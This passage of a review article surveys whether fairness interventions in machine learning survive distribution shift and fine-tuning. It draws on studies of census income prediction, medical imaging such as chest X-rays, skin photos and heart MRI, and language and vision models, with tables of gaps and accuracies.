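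Jones and colleagues prove that removing group information cannot be both effective and harmless if the training and test populations are the same. A method is effective if it removes group information that ordinary training would have kept. An ideally trained model keeps only what helps it predict the label, so group information must have been useful in the training data. A method is harmless if the remaining features predict the test labels as well as the full image does, so group information must be useless in the test data. These two requirements contradict each other when the populations are the same.

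The proof assumes unlimited data and a network that ignores irrelevant features, but real networks may not ignore them. It also concerns accuracy on the recorded labels, so a developer who wants demographic parity for its own sake, or who thinks the labels are wrong, may accept lower accuracy.

*Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) gives a lower bound on that loss when prevalence differs between groups. If a representation satisfies demographic parity, at least one group must have an error rate of at least half the difference in label rates. With disease rates of 50% and 25%, that is 12.5%. A patient from the first group is twice as likely to have the disease, so even a perfect diagnosis reveals something about group, and removing all group information also removes some information about the disease.

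The proof does not establish whether the method helps when the bias disappears after training. Jones and colleagues tested this on chest X-rays, skin images and photographs of the retina, in 660 training runs covering 11 combinations of dataset and protected attribute. They treated the original data as unbiased and created biased training sets from it by corrupting one group's images, dropping some of its cases or changing its labels. They always tested on unbiased data.

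The adversarial method never clearly beat ordinary training for either group when the training data was unbiased, as the proof predicts. With biased data, it raised accuracy for the disadvantaged group only when the bias was in presentation and the images made group membership easy to detect. It gave little benefit when the bias was in prevalence or annotation.

When group membership was hard to detect, the method substantially reduced accuracy for both groups. Across the 11 combinations, the change in accuracy was more favorable when a separate network could identify the group from the image more reliably (rank correlations of 0.60 and 0.56 for the two groups). Jones and colleagues suggest that when the image contains only faint traces of the group, these are mixed with signs of the disease, and the adversary removes both. Developers might not expect removing a faint signal to do this much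 damage.

The injected biases may not resemble real ones. Testing on real biases is difficult because it requires an unbiased dataset, and a hospital that had one could train on it directly.

### Guarantees for a range of future populations

A developer with no data from the future population may still be able to set limits on how far it will differ from the current one. *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon, 2026) does this for each group's share of the population. If a model accepts 80% of one group and 40% of the other, its overall acceptance rate is 0.8 − 0.4π, where π is the second group's share. The size of the slope, 0.4, is the demographic parity gap. A model therefore satisfies demographic parity exactly when its overall acceptance rate is the same for every mix of the two groups. Similarly, it satisfies equality of opportunity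 exactly when its overall true positive rate is the same for every mix of the two groups among positives.

The method changes both the training data and the training objective. It trains 30 logistic regressions, each on data weighted to imitate a different group share, and averages their outputs. A constraint on the average keeps the acceptance rate close to a target t over the whole range of shares. The developer chooses the range and the target without needing to know the future share. For demographic parity, however, the guarantee assumes that the distribution of features and labels within each group does not change.

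Under that assumption the demographic parity gap can't change, as the first row of the shift table shows, so an ordinary constraint that achieves parity in the old population achieves it for every group mix. Taturyan and colleagues add control over the acceptance rate itself. Two models can both have a 2-point gap while one accepts far more people than the lender intended.

In tests on Adult and COMPAS, the method stayed closest to its target for every group mix, though for demographic parity on Adult it lost more accuracy than the alternatives. When trained on California census data and applied to 11 other states, it was again the closest to its target, but its acceptance rate still varied somewhat with racial composition because the states differ in more than group shares.

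Changes in features need a different kind of guarantee. Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi (2025), in *From Fragile to Certified*, calculate the largest fairness gap a model could have in any population within a chosen distance δ of the data. They use the Wasserstein distance, which is based on how far people's features would have to move to turn one population into the other. They define the distance as infinite if anyone's group or label would also have to change, so the group shares and label rates stay fixed.

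In the simplest version, each person's features can move by at most δ, so only people within δ of the decision boundary can receive a different decision. The worst-case gap is then no larger than

current gap + (share of people within δ of the boundary) / (share of people in the smaller of the two sets compared)

Suppose 2% of the loan applicants are that close to the boundary. For demographic parity, the smaller set is group B, which makes up 40% of applicants, and the second term is 5 points. For equality of opportunity, the smaller set is group B's repayers, who make up 10% of applicants, and the term is 20 points. Small groups are therefore hard to certify. Models that meet a constraint by placing many people just above or below the threshold are also hard to certify, and Deza and colleagues found that constraints at a single threshold tend to produce such models.

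Ehyaei and colleagues also prove that, with enough data, the worst-case gap calculated from a sample is very likely to be at least as large as the gap in the population the sample came from. They tested this by training 10,000 support vector machines on samples of 1,000 home-equity credit applications. The worst-case gap usually exceeded the gap on the full dataset. An auditor can apply the calculation to any finished model with a smooth score, and a developer can use it as a constraint in training.

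The auditor still has to choose δ and can't tell from the training data how far incomes or job histories will move in the next ten years. With a small δ, the auditor may certify a model that later becomes unfair, but a large δ may make it impossible to certify any useful model. The certificate also doesn't cover the earlier example in which group B's share of positives fell from 50% to 30%, because it applies only if label rates stay fixed.

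## Tests on other states, later years and other hospitals

Real populations usually differ in several ways at once, so a lender or hospital can't predict from theory alone whether a fair model will stay fair on a new population. Researchers can check by training a model on data from one place or year and testing it on data from another. Census surveys and medical images suit such tests because comparable records exist for many places and often include people's sex, age or race.

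### Fifty states and four years

In *Retiring Adult*, Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) counted more than 300 fairness papers that had used the Adult census data. They traced the data to a 1994 survey and found that its label is unusual. Only 24% of people, 12% of Black people and 11% of women earned more than the $50,000 cutoff. A model that predicts a low income for every woman is therefore right for 89% of them. Logistic regression is 85% accurate overall but 91.4% accurate for Black people and 92.7% for women, whereas models more often do worse on disadvantaged groups.

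To see how much the income cutoff matters, Ding and colleagues rebuilt the dataset with exact incomes and varied the cutoff from $6,000 to about $70,000. At each cutoff, they trained boosted trees and applied LFR, the reductions method or group thresholds, aiming for demographic parity. Enforcing parity reduced accuracy much more at a cutoff near $25,000 than near $50,000, probably because the groups' label rates differ most in the middle of the income range. With the reductions method, the equality of opportunity gap also grew steadily as the cutoff rose. A result on Adult may therefore not hold even for the same people if the cutoff changes.

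They then built new datasets from a larger census survey. These cover five prediction tasks, all 50 states and Puerto Rico, and every year from 2014 to 2018. The main task again predicts whether a person's income is above $50,000, and the parity gap compares white and Black people.

The effects of interventions varied widely between states, even when the training and test data came from the same state. LFR reduced the parity gap by 10% in some states and by almost nothing in others. Group thresholds lowered accuracy by less than 1% in some states and by nearly 5% in others. Some of this variation is probably noise, since some groups are very small in a few states.

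Ding and colleagues tested transfer between states only for ordinary boosted trees and boosted trees with group thresholds. For both, accuracy and the parity gap could each rise or fall unpredictably, and a model with parity in its home state could lose it in another. They didn't test LFR or the reductions method, so the experiment can't show whether a data or an objective intervention would have carried over better.

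The test over time did include all three interventions. Models trained on national data from 2014 became slightly less accurate on data from each later year up to 2018, but their parity gaps stayed almost constant, with or without an intervention. The pattern was similar for equality of opportunity and for the other tasks.

The fixed $50,000 cutoff is one likely reason. As wages rise, more people with the same job and education earn more than that, so old predictions become less accurate. Demographic parity doesn't depend on the labels, so it changes only if people's features do, and a country's features change little in four years. They differ much more between states. None of this explains why equality of opportunity, which does depend on the labels, was also stable.

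LFR's stability is less meaningful than it seems because LFR wasn't very fair to begin with. The table shows the 2018 results for one model trained on the whole country and for separate models in each state. It lists the gap (the white acceptance rate minus the Black acceptance rate, in percentage points), followed by accuracy.

| Method | One national model | Separate state models |
|---|---|---|
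| Ordinary boosted trees | 17.7 / 81.7% | 16.9 / 82.8% |
| LFR | 16.6 / 78.7% | 14.0 / 79.4% |
| Group thresholds | 0.3 / 79.2% | −0.6 / 80.2% |

Nationally, LFR lowered accuracy by 3 points and the gap by only 1.1. Ding and colleagues took its settings from a tutorial on the Adult dataset, so it may have done badly partly because those settings didn't suit the national data.

Every method was more accurate when applied state by state, but this could have widened the national gap. Suppose a model accepts 60% of both groups in one state and 40% of both in another. If 75% of white people but only 25% of Black people live in the first state, the national rates are 55% and 45%. This effect was small in the census data, where thresholds set state by state left a national gap of only 0.6 points. A lender with enough local data therefore has good reason to repeat the intervention in each state.

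### Twenty years later

In *How Robust is Your Fairness?*, Wang, Hong and colleagues (2022) tested a much longer interval. They trained small neural networks on Adult and tested them on the new census datasets for 2014 and 2015, with sex as the protected attribute.

They compared three objective interventions. Adversarial debiasing trains an adversary on the network's predictions, while LAFTR (Learned Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations) trains one on its internal features. CUMA, their own method, adds a third term to adversarial training:

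L_P − αL_A + γ · MMD²(C_A, C_B)

As before, L_P is the prediction loss, L_A is the adversary's loss and MMD measures the distance between two distributions. C_A and C_B are the distributions of loss curvature in the two groups. Curvature measures how sharply the loss bends around the trained network, and Wang and colleagues treat it as a sign of how fast errors will grow when the data change.

Suppose a shift of size d raises a group's loss by ½cd², where c is the curvature. A shift of 0.4 then adds 0.16 to the loss of a group with c = 2 and 0.04 to the loss of a group with c = 0.5. Two groups with equal loss in the training population would have unequal loss in the new one. CUMA tries to prevent this by making the groups' curvatures similar.

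The table adds together the gaps in true and false positive rates, in percentage points.

| Method | Adult test set | 2014 | 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 15.45 | 14.28 | 14.65 |
| LAFTR | 11.96 | 13.95 | 14.80 |
| Adversarial debiasing | 5.92 | 8.25 | 10.16 |
| CUMA | 4.77 | 6.33 | 8.20 |

The ordinary network's gap didn't grow, so the later data were not harder to treat fairly. Instead, the corrections wore off. LAFTR's advantage of 3.5 points over ordinary training shrank to 0.3 points in 2014 and disappeared in 2015. Adversarial debiasing kept just under half of its 9.5-point advantage in 2015, and CUMA kept about 60% of its 10.7 points. (Another table in the paper gives adversarial debiasing a 2015 gap of 12.35, which would leave it only a quarter of its advantage.)

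Wang and colleagues conclude that even slight shifts can easily break the fairness of existing methods, but the shift from 1994 to 2015 isn't slight. The cutoff stayed at $50,000 while wages rose, which changed what the label meant. In 1994, 24% of people were above the cutoff, compared with 37% in the 2018 version of the task. A change like that can break equalised odds, and it probably explains much of the contrast with the stable results for 2014 to 2018.

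Their experiment on face photographs is also less discouraging than they suggest. They trained networks on young faces to predict sex, with the label "chubby" as the protected attribute. On older faces, LAFTR's gap rose from 31.0 points to 35.9, but the ordinary network's rose too, from 37.4 to 40.5, so LAFTR kept most of its advantage.

None of these tests included a data intervention. Roh and colleagues' experiment with matched resampling covered a similar interval, but it combined the two approaches.

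### Finding out what has changed

Hospitals often use diagnostic models trained partly on data from other hospitals' patients. In *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022) studied a network that identifies skin conditions from photographs. The network was trained on 12,024 cases from a remote dermatology service in two US states. Among new patients of the same service, the largest difference in accuracy between age groups was 1.05 percentage points. On 1,843 cases from Colombia, the largest difference was 12.86 points.

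To find out why, they drew a simple causal diagram in which age and sex affect the skin condition, and all three affect the image. They then made three comparisons between the populations:

1. The distribution of age and sex.
2. How common each condition is among people of the same age and sex.
3. The images of people with the same age, sex and condition.

The second and third comparisons need weights. Suppose people over 65 make up 20% of the US cases and 40% of the Colombian ones. A condition that mainly affects older people would look more common in Colombia even if it were equally common at every age. Schrouff and colleagues weight each case by one divided by its age group's share of the dataset, so an older US patient gets a weight of 5 and an older Colombian patient gets 2.5. Both age groups then have the same total weight in both countries, so any remaining difference isn't due to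 age.

The Colombian patients were older than the US patients, three conditions occurred at different rates, and the images differed too. Among older women with one common type of benign growth, for example, the median case had five photographs in Colombia and three in the US. No standard guarantee covers all these changes at once.

The tests require labelled cases from the new hospital and depend on the causal diagram being right. With few cases they can miss a change, so a developer can use them to find problems but not to rule them out.

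Schrouff and colleagues also showed that correcting a model in one setting can do harm in another. They trained a network on 17,641 patients in general intensive care units to predict stays of more than three days, and tested it on 10,442 patients in the same hospital's cardiac units. Accuracy differed by about 7 points between age groups in both types of unit, but the network did relatively badly on people aged 45 to 64 in the general units and relatively well on them in the cardiac units.

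They then adjusted the network's outputs to equalise error rates between age groups in the general units. This reduced the equalised odds gap almost to zero in those units, but in the cardiac units the gap rose from 0.05 to 0.16 and the difference in accuracy rose to 11.4 points. The changed pattern may explain this, since a correction that helps a group in one unit can add to an advantage the group already has in another. The experiment used post-processing, but a penalty or a set of weights fitted to the general units would have the same problem.

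### Eleven algorithms on medical images

Zong, Yang and Hospedales (2022), in *MEDFAIR*, tested changes to the data and changes to the training objective under the same conditions. They trained more than 7,000 models on ten medical datasets, including X-rays, skin photographs and brain scans. The eleven algorithms were ordinary training, resampling to equal group sizes, and nine methods that change training or the network. The nine included GroupDRO, LAFTR and two general robustness methods that don't use group membership.

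They ranked the algorithms on each combination of dataset and protected attribute, then tested whether the average ranks differed. No algorithm was significantly better than ordinary training in overall AUC, the worst group's AUC or the AUC gap, either on new patients from the same dataset or on outside data. Some algorithms ranked above ordinary training on new patients from the same dataset but below it on outside data.

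SWAD, which averages a network's weights over many training steps, ranked first for overall and worst-group AUC in both settings, but even its lead was not significant. It sometimes improved performance for every group while widening the gap between them.

The outside test was small, with only two pairs of datasets. One pair was CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR, chest X-rays from California and Boston. The other was 550 brain scans from weaker magnets and 110 from stronger ones. Counting each protected attribute separately, and assuming that Zong and colleagues tested each pair in both directions, there were ten comparisons. By the standard formula for their test, an algorithm then has to rank nearly five places above ordinary training on average before the difference is significant, so a modest benefit could easily go undetected.

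The criterion for selecting a trained model mattered more than the training algorithm. When Zong and colleagues selected ordinary models by the worst group's AUC instead of overall AUC, the models performed significantly better for that group when tested on patients from the same dataset, with no significant loss overall.

### 3,456 chest X-ray models

The largest test on outside hospitals comes from Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, a different team from the one behind IFFair. They trained networks on 70% of a Boston dataset of 357,167 chest X-rays, about 250,000 images, and tested them on datasets from California, Maryland, Spain and Vietnam. The 3,456 models came from every combination of:

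- four tasks: recognising an enlarged heart (cardiomegaly), fluid around the lungs (effusion), a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) or a normal X-ray ("no finding");
- four attributes: age, sex, race, and sex and race together;
- six algorithms;
- 12 settings for each algorithm;
- three random seeds.

The algorithms were ordinary training, resampling, GroupDRO, two adversarial methods (DANN and CDANN) and a moving average of the network's weights. DANN (domain-adversarial neural network) trains the network so that an adversary cannot identify a patient's group from its internal features. CDANN does the same among patients with the same diagnosis. Yang and colleagues class both resampling and GroupDRO as ways of reweighting groups, but by the rule used here only resampling is a data intervention.

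The fairness gap was the difference between two groups in the share of ill patients the model missed. That share is the false negative rate for the three diseases and the false positive rate for "no finding", where a positive prediction means the patient is healthy.

On new patients from Boston, ordinary networks had gaps of up to 30 percentage points between people aged 18 to 40 and those aged 80 to 100. Resampling narrowed the gaps in some cases. GroupDRO and DANN could almost close them while keeping AUC similar, though fairer models sometimes had worse calibration and precision.

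Yang and colleagues also froze each network's features and trained a simple classifier to predict patients' age, sex or race from them. Networks whose features allowed more accurate predictions had larger fairness gaps in Boston. For "no finding" and age, the correlation was 0.82.

### Fairness in Boston and fairness elsewhere

Models with a higher AUC in Boston also had a higher AUC elsewhere, but fairness carried over much less reliably. For each of the 16 combinations of task and attribute, Yang and colleagues calculated the correlation between a model's gap in Boston and its gap on the combined outside data. The correlation was 0.98 for effusion and age, so models that were fairer in Boston were almost always fairer elsewhere. It was −0.50 for pneumothorax and the combination of sex and race, so models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. Five of the 16 correlations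 were negative, and three more were between 0 and 0.5.

A shift can harm one group more than another. A network trained in California to recognise normal X-rays had almost the same false positive rate for men and women there. In Boston, that rate rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 points for men, leaving a gap of 3.2 points that a developer could not have predicted from the gap in California.

Yang and colleagues then asked how a developer with data only from Boston should choose a model. They tried eight rules for choosing among the models whose AUC was close to that of the best ordinary network. They judged each rule by how much the chosen model's gap on data from outside Boston exceeded the smallest gap any of the models achieved there. Choosing the model that revealed least about patients' groups worked better than choosing the one with the smallest gap in Boston.

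In a second comparison, they took the model from each algorithm that was fairest in Boston and measured its excess gap on outside datasets. DANN had the smallest average excess gap across 42 combinations of outside dataset, task and attribute. This is the best evidence so far that changing the training objective can carry fairness over to new hospitals better than the alternatives, including a change to the training data.

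### Weighing the two benchmarks

Yang and colleagues found an advantage for adversarial training, while Zong and colleagues found no significant advantage for any method. Yang and colleagues measured the average gap in missed cases, where a few large improvements can decide the result, whereas Zong and colleagues measured how consistently a method ranked above others. Zong and colleagues didn't test DANN, but they did test LAFTR, which works in a similar way.

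The statistical evidence in the 2024 study is also weaker than it looks. The reported p-value for DANN against ordinary training is about 10⁻¹¹⁷, but with 42 results for each method, the test used can't give a value below about 10⁻²⁴. The study must therefore have applied the test to the 1,000 averages it generated by resampling those results. Generating more averages would make the p-value smaller without adding any evidence.

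The 42 combinations also overlap, because they all start from networks trained in Boston and the same X-rays appear under several tasks and attributes. Only the Californian dataset records race, so just eight of the 42 concern race or the combination of sex and race.

Some of the gaps are also very imprecise. The Vietnamese dataset has 6,354 images, and only 0.7% of them, about 44, show a collapsed lung. If these are split evenly between men and women and a model misses half of them, the gap between the sexes has a standard error of about 15 percentage points.

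Yang and colleagues chose the decision threshold separately for each dataset, which requires labelled X-rays from each new hospital. A hospital that kept the Boston threshold could see a different gap.

On balance, DANN's lower average gap is stronger evidence than the lack of a significant result in *MEDFAIR*, because *MEDFAIR*'s outside test could have detected only a very consistent advantage. The DANN result applies only to chest X-rays and one training hospital, and the gap may not be smaller at every new site. It is also consistent with Jones and colleagues' finding that adversarial training helps only under particular kinds of bias.

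### Adding synthetic images

Resampling can only repeat or drop images a developer already has, while a generative model can produce new ones. Ktena, Wiles and colleagues (*Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts*, 2024) trained diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise, and added the generated images to the real training data. A developer can use such a model to generate images of a given diagnosis, or of a diagnosis in patients of a given sex, to fill gaps in the data.

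The chest X-ray experiment used 201,055 images from CheXpert for training and 17,723 from the US National Institutes of Health for testing. In relative terms, the synthetic images raised average AUC on the outside data by 5.2% and narrowed the AUC gap between men and women by 44.6%. The outside data has no race labels, so the 31.7% reduction in the race gap was measured only on new patients from CheXpert.

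The generator in this comparison received only the diagnosis, not the patient's sex, so the narrower gap may have come from more varied training images rather than a better balance of men and women.

In dermatology, Ktena and colleagues directly compared synthetic images with oversampling. They trained classifiers on US cases, with at most 100 or 1,000 images from the under-represented sex, and tested them on Australian cases. Oversampling slightly narrowed the gap between the sexes, but synthetic images had a larger effect. In the more skewed case, synthetic images raised the detection rate for high-risk conditions such as melanoma by 63.5% on the Australian data, relative to ordinary training, and also narrowed the gap.

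However, the image generator had also trained on unlabelled photographs from the outside sites, including the Australian one. The dermatology method therefore used information about the new population that oversampling lacked. That makes it useful to a hospital that can contribute unlabelled images before training, but the result doesn't show how well it would work at a site that contributed none. The study also didn't compare synthetic images with a method that builds fairness into the training objective.

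### Oversampling heart scans

Lee, Puyol-Anton and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding-informed Bias Mitigation for Fair CMR Segmentation*, trained networks to outline parts of the heart on magnetic resonance scans. To create a clear disparity, they used a training set of 4,221 white people and 15 Black people from UK Biobank, a large health study.

They scored each outline by its overlap with an expert's, on a scale from 0 to 1, and measured the gap as the median score for white people minus the median for Black people. They then tested some of the networks on 84 patients at a London hospital. Earlier work had traced much of the disparity to parts of the image outside the heart, so they tried a second data intervention, in which one network locates the heart and another outlines it on a cropped image.

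| Method | Biobank, full image | Biobank, cropped | London, full image | London, cropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.050 | 0.021 | 0.007 | 0.014 |
| Oversampling | 0.003 | 0.016 | 0.012 | 0.008 |
| Reweighing by group size | 0.059 | 0.016 | Not reported | Not reported |
| GroupDRO | 0.028 | 0.012 | Not reported | Not reported |

On full images from Biobank, oversampling almost eliminated the gap, while reweighing made it slightly worse. Both methods give the two groups equal influence on average. Oversampling does this by putting as many Black as white people in each training batch. With reweighing, only about one draw in 282 is a Black person, who then gets a very large weight, and this may make training erratic. Lee and colleagues suggest instead that reweighing shifted too much weight away from the white majority, whose scans may be harder to outline.

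On cropped images, GroupDRO had the smallest gap. Whether the data intervention or the objective intervention ranked higher thus depended on cropping, which is itself a change to the data.

In London, oversampling on full images didn't narrow the gap, but the ordinary network's gap was only 0.007. That was not significantly different from zero, and with 30 white and 54 Black patients its standard error is also about 0.007. The test therefore provides little evidence about whether oversampling transfers. With cropping, oversampling reduced the gap from 0.014 to 0.008, but the difference between the groups was not significant before or after.

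Cropping had a clearer effect on accuracy. In London it raised the ordinary network's median score from 0.886 to 0.917 for white patients and from 0.879 to 0.903 for Black patients. Adding oversampling raised the scores further, to 0.928 and 0.920. Removing a known source of bias from the images therefore improved accuracy for both groups at a new hospital but didn't reliably narrow the gap between them.

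### Results by type of intervention

The table lists these tests and two from the previous section. "None" means the study tested no fairness method of that kind on the new population.

| Study | Shift | Objective methods | Data methods | What transferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues | One US state to another | None | None | Group thresholds could lose parity |
| Ding and colleagues | US, 2014 to 2015–2018 | Reductions | LFR | Parity gaps stayed stable for both, but LFR had little effect to lose |
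| Wang and colleagues | Adult to census data from 2014 and 2015 | Adversarial debiasing, LAFTR, CUMA | None | CUMA kept most of its advantage by 2015, adversarial debiasing less than half and LAFTR none |
| Roh and colleagues | Adult to census data from the 2010s | Several | Matched resampling, combined with an objective method | The combination was fairer than objective methods alone |
| Taturyan and colleagues (2026) | California to 11 other states | Constraint on an average of 30 models | Weighting to imitate different group shares, in the same method | Acceptance rates stayed closest to the target but still varied |
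| Schrouff and colleagues | General to cardiac intensive care | None | None | Post-processing widened the gap |
| Zong and colleagues | Two pairs of medical datasets | GroupDRO, LAFTR and others | Resampling | No method significantly beat ordinary training |
| Yang and colleagues | Boston to five outside X-ray datasets | GroupDRO, DANN, CDANN | Resampling | DANN had the smallest average excess gap |
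| Ktena and colleagues | CheXpert to another X-ray dataset | None | Synthetic images | The sex gap narrowed by 44.6% |
| Ktena and colleagues | US to Australian skin images | None | Synthetic images, oversampling | Both narrowed the sex gap, synthetic images by more |
| Lee and colleagues | UK Biobank to a London hospital | None | Oversampling, cropping | Accuracy rose with cropping; the test was too small to judge the gap |

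## Pre-trained models: whether an intervention survives fine-tuning

In most of the tests so far, the people who wanted a fair model also controlled its training. But many developers now start with a large base model that another organisation has trained on general data. They then fine-tune it, which means they continue training it on a smaller dataset for their own task. An upstream intervention changes the base model before fine-tuning, and a downstream intervention changes the fine-tuning itself. Either can change the data or the training objective.

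With an upstream intervention, a provider could correct the model once before release, and the developers who use it wouldn't need to know anyone's group. But ordinary fine-tuning may undo the correction, because it changes the same weights with no fairness term in the objective. Developers could instead intervene downstream, during fine-tuning, but the base model has already learned its associations by then, and the new dataset may be too small to remove them.

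### A penalty before fine-tuning

Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2021) tested upstream intervention on the 2019 language model RoBERTa in *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*. They trained the model on one labelled dataset with a fairness term in the objective, discarded the final classification layer, and fine-tuned the rest on a second dataset without the fairness term.

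One task was detecting hate speech, where classifiers often flag harmless sentences such as "I am a Muslim". The fairness term was

α Σ φ(w, x)²

Here φ(w, x) is the change in the model's prediction after deleting the word w from the text x, and the sum covers words that name groups. The disparity measure adds up how far each group term's false positive rate is from the overall rate on 77,000 template sentences. The table gives this total (lower is fairer) for two datasets, the Gab Hate Corpus and posts from the white supremacist forum Stormfront.

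| Training | Gab, then more Gab | Stormfront, then Gab | Gab, then Stormfront |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second dataset only, no penalty | 21.5 | 20.0 | 11.5 |
| Both datasets, no penalty | 17.7 | 14.0 | 8.3 |
| Both datasets, penalty on the first | 10.0 | 12.2 | 6.9 |
| Second dataset only, with penalty | 4.8 | 4.2 | 3.8 |

The third row shows less disparity than the first in every case, which is the basis for the conclusion that mitigation carries over. The second row is a better baseline, though, because extra training on a related task reduced the disparity even without a penalty. Compared with that row, the upstream penalty lowered the score by 7.7 when both datasets came from Gab, but by only 1.8 and 1.4 when the source changed, which is less than the spread between runs.

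A downstream penalty worked much better, but it reduced accuracy more. On Gab, it lowered F1, which combines precision and recall, from 49.6 to 43.4, whereas F1 was 49.9 with the upstream penalty on Stormfront.

Upstream intervention did better on a different problem, classifiers wrongly flagging tweets in African American English. Ordinary fine-tuning left 78.8% of these tweets unflagged. Adding an adversary during fine-tuning lowered this to 77.5%, while adding one during upstream training raised it to 81.2%. Upstream training without an adversary gave 79.0%, so most of the gain here came from the adversary.

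Moving a model to a different task could also add bias. Jin and colleagues trained RoBERTa to predict occupations from biographies and then fine-tuned it to work out whom a pronoun refers to. The difference in F1 between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences was 8.0 points without the occupation training, 10.5 with it, and 9.3 when that training included an adversary.

Freezing the upstream weights preserved the correction in only one of three tests. On the tweets, freezing cut the share left unflagged from 81.2% to 64.8%. A frozen network can't learn new features for the new task, so the classifier may rely on simple cues such as dialect.

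### When the fine-tuning data matters more

Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, reached a much more pessimistic conclusion with the same language model. They fine-tuned it to predict occupations from more than 400,000 online biographies and to detect toxic comments on Wikipedia. For occupations, they divided the true positive rate for she/her biographies by the rate for he/him biographies. For comments, they compared the false positive rate among comments containing each identity term with the overall rate.

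Before fine-tuning, the researchers altered the base model by adding noise to its word embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent words), replacing all its weights with random ones, or subtracting the direction in the embeddings most associated with gender. Subtracting the gender direction weakened the base model's own associations between pronouns and jobs, but the classifier still recognised surgeons with he/him pronouns 1.3 times as often as those with she/her pronouns. Even when they subtracted it at 50 times the normal strength, the gaps across occupations had a correlation of 0.96 with the original gaps.

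The fine-tuning data predicted the gaps better than the base model's bias did. A 10% increase in an occupation's share of she/her biographies was associated with a 6.5% increase in the ratio of true positive rates. Lowering the base model's bias by as much as debiasing did for nurses was associated with only a 0.5% change in that ratio.

Rebalancing the fine-tuning data didn't help much either. When Steed and colleagues dropped biographies until each occupation had equal numbers of each pronoun, the new gaps correlated at 0.94 with the old ones. Deleting comments that mentioned identity terms also left the pattern largely intact, unless the model had no pre-training. RoBERTa would label the word "gay" by itself as toxic, apparently because of how people use it on the web.

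Baksi, Singh and Joshi (2024), in *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need*, repeated the experiment with BERT. Resampling again failed. They then deleted the 75 words whose embeddings were closest to "he" and "she", and the bias fell for every occupation. As in the loan example with home ownership, rebalancing left in place the features that reveal a person's group, and deleting those features reduced the bias.

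### How far the two results conflict

The two teams intervened in different things. Jin and colleagues trained the base model on a labelled task close to the final one, with a term aimed at the very errors they later measured. Steed and colleagues mostly changed word embeddings, with no task in view. Their measures differed too. Jin and colleagues' clearest gains were on template sentences. On ordinary Stormfront test posts, the disparity was 18.1 without upstream training and 18.0 with the upstream penalty, which is close to what Steed and colleagues would predict. (Jin and colleagues consider this measure less reliable, because few posts mention each group.)

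Correlations can also understate an intervention's effect. If rebalancing halved the gap for every occupation, the correlation between old and new gaps would still be 1. Steed and colleagues describe the gaps themselves as fairly stable, but in the toxicity task, removing 10% of the mentions of a term was associated with a 7.2% fall in its false positive rate.

In *Bias after Prompting*, Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) argue that earlier researchers missed the transfer of bias because they measured bias differently before and after adaptation. Their own study adapted Llama, Falcon and Mistral models by prompting, with or without examples, instead of fine-tuning. Before and after prompting, they measured how much more often a model picks an occupation when the sentence contains "he" instead of "she". The two measurements had a correlation of at least 0.94 across occupations, and the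 correlation stayed above 0.90 when they varied the examples, including their balance between groups.

But in the largest Llama model, the average size of the bias fell from 22.0% to 9.9% with a plain instruction, although the direction of each stereotype stayed the same. Prompting also leaves the weights unchanged, so these results are weak evidence about fine-tuning.

### Correcting inherited bias in vision models

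Rebalancing has worked better on images. In *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, Wang and Russakovsky (2023) created a biased base model by training a mid-sized image network to classify people as men or women. They then fine-tuned every layer on CelebA photographs. With 1,024 fine-tuning images, the base model's bias carried over to four of the 11 attributes they tested. The bias faded with more images, after about 500 for earrings and about 4,000 for bags under the eyes.

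The researchers then tried to correct the bias of existing base models by changing the fine-tuning set. In the original data for this test, women made up 20% of the people with bags under their eyes. The researchers raised that share in the fine-tuning set but kept the test set the same. The table shows the resulting gap, which is the difference in false positive rates between men and women in percentage points, followed by the AUC.

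| Women's share | New images | Reweighted images |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (original) | 46 / 0.88 | 45 / 0.89 |
| 30% | 27 / 0.88 | 34 / 0.89 |
| 40% | 5 / 0.85 | 17 / 0.86 |

Replacing some images with new ones worked better than reweighting the existing ones, but reweighting still removed more than half of the gap. That is more than one might expect from the experiments in which weights lost their effect during long training.

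Correcting for gaps in a base model's training data also took few images. Wang and Russakovsky compared a network pre-trained on ImageNet, whose photographs come mostly from richer countries, with one pre-trained on a more geographically diverse set. They fine-tuned both on 128 images, about 13 of them from Dollar Street, a collection of household objects from around the world. On Dollar Street test images, the ImageNet network was 8.4% accurate and the other 13.1%. Doubling the Dollar Street images to about 26 raised the ImageNet network's accuracy to 21.7%, so a few well-chosen images in fine-tuning helped more than a better base model, at least when the fine-tuning set was this small.

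These experiments didn't include a fairness objective, so they can't show whether a fairness penalty would have worked as well. It is also hard to explain why the results differ from those of Steed and colleagues. The difference may come from the measures used, or from the many clues to gender that biographies contain besides the pronouns the researchers balanced.

### Medical imaging foundation models

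*FairMedFM* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2024; a different team from the language-model study) compared data and objective interventions on pre-trained models. The benchmark covers 20 base models and 17 datasets, but it tested fairness methods for diagnosis on only three datasets. Unlike the hospital studies of networks trained for one task, it adapts general models, using two methods that train few weights. Linear probing freezes the base model and trains only a new final layer. LoRA also freezes the original weights but trains small matrices that modify their effect.

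The table gives average AUC for women and men, in percent, and an equalised odds score on which 100 means equal error rates.

| Method | Women's AUC | Men's AUC | Equalised odds score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probing | 75.5 | 76.0 | 96.1 |
| with resampling | 76.0 | 75.5 | 94.7 |
| with GroupDRO | 75.2 | 75.7 | 95.9 |
| with LAFTR | 76.2 | 75.7 | 95.1 |
| LoRA | 83.3 | 81.3 | 96.2 |
| with resampling | 84.3 | 82.5 | 95.7 |
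| with GroupDRO | 80.0 | 78.7 | 96.7 |
| with LAFTR | 80.1 | 80.7 | 97.9 |

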